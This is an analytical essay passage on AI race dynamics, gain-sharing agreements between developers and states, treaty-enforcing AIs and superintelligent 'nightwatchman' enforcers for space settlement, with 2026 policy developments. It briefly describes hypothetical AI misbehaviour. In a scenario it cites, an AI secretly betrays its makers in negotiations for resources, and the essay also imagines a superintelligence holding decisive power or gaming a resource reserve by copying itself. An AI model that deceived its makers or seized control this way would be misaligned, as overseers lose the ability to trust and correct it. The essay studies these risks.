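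*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) sets out a newer list of commitments for OpenAI. It neither repeats nor withdraws the charter's promise to assist. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could cover more rivals than the charter does, but it doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or commit OpenAI to give up the lead. The charter was still in place after a launch in September 2026, with its definition of AGI unchanged, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

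In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to the Semafor report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Pausing only with a significant lead resembles the rule *s* = Δ/*e*, under which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows. This is reasonable for one company, because a leader far ahead of its nearest rival loses little by pausing. But if every developer adopts the policy and three companies are a month apart, none has a significant lead and none pauses, even though the model predicts the most danger in a close race.

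By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slower race. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down to let safety research and institutions catch up, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes its question from that proposal. The same month, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported a similar wish at OpenAI in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By early December, thezvi had described a second essay by Amodei in *AI #197*. The essay made a five-part proposal for legislation and described steps that Anthropic had already taken without waiting for others.

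OpenAI also paused on its own in September, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said that this had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Such a pause can still be worthwhile. If it lowers *w* from 0.5 to 0.45 and raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.55, the value to the developer rises from 0.35 to about 0.358, but if it raises *a* only to 0.52, the value falls to 0.344. OpenAI was still competitive after its pause. By early December, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi called the latest frontier model.

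In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit reports that the company rejects a race with a single winner and would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. This promise is stronger than the one in OpenAI's charter because it doesn't depend on finding a worthy rival. But it covers only what OpenAI builds, and the company admits that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

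## What could be agreed before the race is decided?

OpenAI could stop guessing about its rivals' standards if it had an agreement with them. The best time to make one is before anybody knows who will win, because each developer might still lose everything and would gain from a promise that the winner will share. Once a developer has won, it has little reason to make that promise.

Suppose two developers are equally likely to win everything, and each one's utility is the square root of its share. Racing gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while a guaranteed half gives each 0.71. Both should therefore agree now to split the result, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

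The follower's terms get worse as the leader pulls ahead. With this utility function, a developer whose chance of winning is *p* will accept any guaranteed share larger than *p*².

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the follower accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% |

The leader will agree to an equal split until its chance of winning passes 71 per cent. When that chance reaches 99 per cent, the leader and its rival have only about 2 per cent of the resources left to bargain over.

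Overconfidence can prevent a deal just as a real lead can. If each developer thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 56 per cent, and no division satisfies both. If a developer is very keen to sign, its rival may also suspect that the developer knows it is behind.

An agent whose utility is proportional to its share, like the paperclip maker, gains nothing from insurance itself, because it values an even chance of getting everything exactly as much as a guaranteed half. It could still gain from an agreement that made the race safer. Suppose the winner's AI has a 50 per cent chance of working as intended if both sides race, and an 80 per cent chance if they slow down and share. If each side is equally likely to win, racing is worth 0.25 to each and sharing is worth 0.4.

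### Dividing the gains in advance

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply the insurance argument to everyone, not just developers. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and most people value each extra dollar less as they get richer. Most people would therefore benefit from a scheme that redistributed some of the winner's gains. They argue that the same is true of power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives. They also argue from fairness that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger from it, so she should share the benefits too.

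The winner could do a great deal for others with a small part of its wealth. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would pay everyone alive about $40,000 a year. That growth would take about six doublings, or half a year if output doubled every month. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that it is most important to ensure the winner's generosity isn't zero. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It would cover any value that a small amount of resources can satisfy and that few people oppose for other reasons.

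This could help the third AI indirectly. The paper's principle of universal benefit covers people who are alive during the transition or could be harmed by it, and the third AI does not exist yet. But the laboratory already wants to settle other planets with people who live good lives, and a few star systems might be enough for that. The paperclip maker's goal would get a small share at most, because no amount of metal would satisfy it.

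It is less clear who would make the winner keep the agreement. According to Bostrom and colleagues, small shares for many values could survive either because many actors keep some power or because one extremely powerful actor is generous. In the first case, the other actors can enforce the agreement. In the second, everyone depends on what the winner wants, so keeping the promise has to be one of its goals before it wins.

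They also describe a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. People facing one might need their own AI advisers to give meaningful consent. This is another reason to settle the terms early, while both sides can still understand them.

### AIs that uphold a treaty

If the winner might break an agreement, the parties could build AIs that would keep it. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with new ones that are loyal to a treaty between them and run on chips that both countries monitor. The treaty then needs no court to enforce it, because the systems that could break it are motivated to keep it.

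Whoever writes a treaty can cheat one of the countries that sign it, even if the treaty is impossible to break. In the same ending, China's AI secretly betrays its makers during the negotiations in return for resources in deep space. Each country would need advisers it could trust before it handed enforcement to a machine, and both would have to check the new AI's goals as it was built.

Unlike the merged agent that makes red and blue paperclips, a treaty AI could leave its makers to pursue their own goals and only stop them from taking more than their shares. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a hypothetical ruling superintelligence called Consensus-1. One commenter describes it as limiting one rival AI to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another to 50 per cent, which leaves at least a quarter for others. Another participant doubts that ownership would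 mean much at such scales. That doubt is reasonable if ownership depends on custom, but Consensus-1 could impose the limits by force. It would then be a singleton, and latecomers would depend on the rules its makers had given it.

### Waiting before settling space

Rivals could also agree to leave most resources in space unclaimed for a while, so that nobody could use them to make a temporary lead permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* raises this danger. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that if groups rush to settle space independently, they will find it much harder to agree later to ban a dangerous weapon or hold a period of reflection.

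If everyone waits to launch, they lose very little, because a century's delay adds only a ten-millionth to a billion-year journey. But a group that waits alone could lose every star to one that doesn't. The powers on Earth would therefore have to detect and stop every secret launch, and they could do this only while none of them was strong enough to ignore the rest.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would do this by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

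Openness about research could help keep insurance attractive. If every developer can use the others' discoveries, leads stay short and nobody can be confident of winning. But commenters on the announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, point out that nobody can take back a published method, and that people might use new methods to make freely available models dangerous. Enforcement relies partly on threatening to destroy a cheating side's computers. In another comment, Hendrycks regards this as a special case of his idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, so it would face the same doubts about whether states would dare to attack.

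The writers put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### An enforcer on every probe

An agreement made on Earth would be hard to enforce in another galaxy. If someone in Andromeda broke a contract, the victim on Earth would learn of it about two million years later. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* briefly suggests sending an enforcer with the settlers, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

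Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. At the destination, it would monitor industrial growth and keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed rules against wasteful racing. It would also stop anyone from seizing other people's property, causing suffering on an enormous scale or, if physics allows it, destroying the universe. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves, and two distant colonies could ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract between them.

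Forethought thinks this would be useful even if every star system could defend itself easily, because strong defences would also protect a colony that was torturing its inhabitants. But the plan has to be in place before the first launch. If one probe leaves without a nightwatchman, its descendants can settle whatever they reach first. So someone must control all launches from the solar system, and the plan leaves open how rival powers would come to accept that control.

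Forethought itself worries first that bad rules could become permanent. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress. Hostile groups could find loopholes in rules that are too narrow, or rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Forethought therefore suggests postponing the launches until people have had time to think, and letting legitimate authorities send updates afterwards. Updates would take millions of years to reach distant galaxies, so the original rules would still matter a great deal.

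A shared flaw would be just as dangerous, because each nightwatchman could overpower the colony it guards. Suppose any one design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If all the nightwatchmen share a design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail. With a hundred independent designs, they almost certainly won't all fail, but there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. Variety is better if a failure harms only the colonies that use the flawed design, but much worse if one rogue colony could destroy everything.

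The plan also requires extensive surveillance. A nightwatchman might have to monitor every large factory and check how people used their computers, which many people would find hard to reconcile with freedom or privacy. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power, and would probably oppose its own plan unless someone could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow set of rules. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies, but nobody could then prevent suffering inside those galaxies.

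The third AI could exist under this system if it was aligned with the nightwatchman or too weak to interfere with it. But like an honest court, the nightwatchman would also enforce a division that left the third AI with nothing.

### Who would own the galaxies?

According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique on LessWrong, the supplement considers releasing a tenth of the resources in space now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. Under this schedule, an AI that arrived twenty years late would miss only the first tenth, provided the rules let it claim from the others.

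One objection in the critique is that people could sell their claims. When Russia gave its citizens shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply and a few buyers gained control. Someone with a thousand galaxies might also live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, because computers that run minds need energy. The critique's proposed remedy is a ban on sales. A commenter on the announcement doubts that most people would sell even without a ban, because if everyone got a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy many of them out.

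Later rounds would also reward people for copying themselves, if each copy could claim a share. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same problem with votes, and one of their solutions is to divide a person's voting rights between the original and the copy, so that the total stays the same. If shares of space followed this rule, nobody could gain by copying themselves. But a new AI would own only what its makers gave it, so the laboratory would have to pass on its own share to the third AI.

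All of this assumes that a superintelligence will respect the claims. In a discussion of *On owning galaxies*, one participant accepts that a misaligned AI would leave nobody anything, and that an AI devoted to the moral good might redistribute all wealth. Old claims would be most likely to survive if AI kept following its developer's specification, as it roughly does now. Their survival would then depend on what the specification required the AI to protect.

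### What can one developer do alone?

A developer can decide what its own AI should want without a treaty. It can start by publicly promising to share, though a promise in a press statement gives nobody a legal claim. It could instead give some of its shares to an independent fund that would pay everyone. Courts could protect that fund as long as they had power over the company. After that, the AI itself would have to keep the promise.

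The developer could give its AI a goal that is easy to satisfy, though the AI might still take extra resources as a safeguard. A goal of keeping a reserve for later agents would protect them more directly, but the developer would have to specify it carefully.

The AI would have to guard the reserve. If it just left a tenth of the asteroids alone, the pi calculator would take them. The goal would also have to define who counts as a later agent, or the AI could build a copy of itself and give the reserve to that. The reserve would have to be within latecomers' reach too, because a tenth of everything would be of little use if it lay in galaxies that nobody could get to in time.

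Rivals would also want evidence that the reserve was real. They may be unable to read a finished AI's goals, but outside evaluators could watch the training, examine the instructions and test whether the AI gives up resources when it has promised to. These checks would not prove how the AI would behave once nobody could stop it, but they could show that the developer had tried to keep its word, which a rival could not learn from a public statement.

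### Would rivals exploit a generous developer?

A developer that slows down may lose the race, but promising to share doesn't help a rival get ahead, because the promise takes effect only if the developer wins. The promise may be one-sided, however, in which case the developer would share if it won and get nothing if it lost.

For each of the two equally placed developers from the start of this section, making no promise is worth 0.5.

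| Share promised to the loser | Value if only one side keeps its promise (to that side) | Value if both do | Promise pays if the rival is at least this likely to keep its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.497 | 0.55 | 5% |

A developer that promises to share half of the reachable universe takes a serious risk that its rival is dishonest. Promising 1 per cent would give up very little, and that share would still be a vast amount for people who mainly wanted to survive and live well. A cautious developer could therefore commit to a small reserve now and offer a larger one on condition that its rivals match it.

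Even a one-sided promise might make the race safer. It would make losing less terrible for the rival, which lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. With less enmity, every team has less reason to skip precautions. The promise acts as insurance, which often makes people more careless, but the rival would benefit only if the developer's AI worked, so it would have more to lose from a disaster. The promise wouldn't influence a rival that didn't believe it or that wanted to rule everyone.

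### Where joint restraint stood in late 2026

Amodei's September call for developers to slow down shows the limits of what companies can do alone. A slowdown by American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and neither government could easily tell what the other country's developers were doing in private.

Later that month, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called them an AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating over machines far beyond human ability.

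On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange may be the most useful part, since each side gains if its rival's AI works as intended. The incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't stop either from racing.

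Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Three days later, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The insurance argument predicts this reluctance, since a country that expects to win has less reason to accept limits than one that fears it is behind.

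The meeting did produce one new commitment. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is hard to check, because a rival can't easily see whether an officer considered a machine's advice or simply approved it.

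None of these commitments limits how fast either country builds more capable AI or covers how a winner would share what it gained. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. But their trade truce has a deadline in January, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China was already threatening countermeasures over the new restrictions. The dispute over chips may therefore leave little time for anything else.
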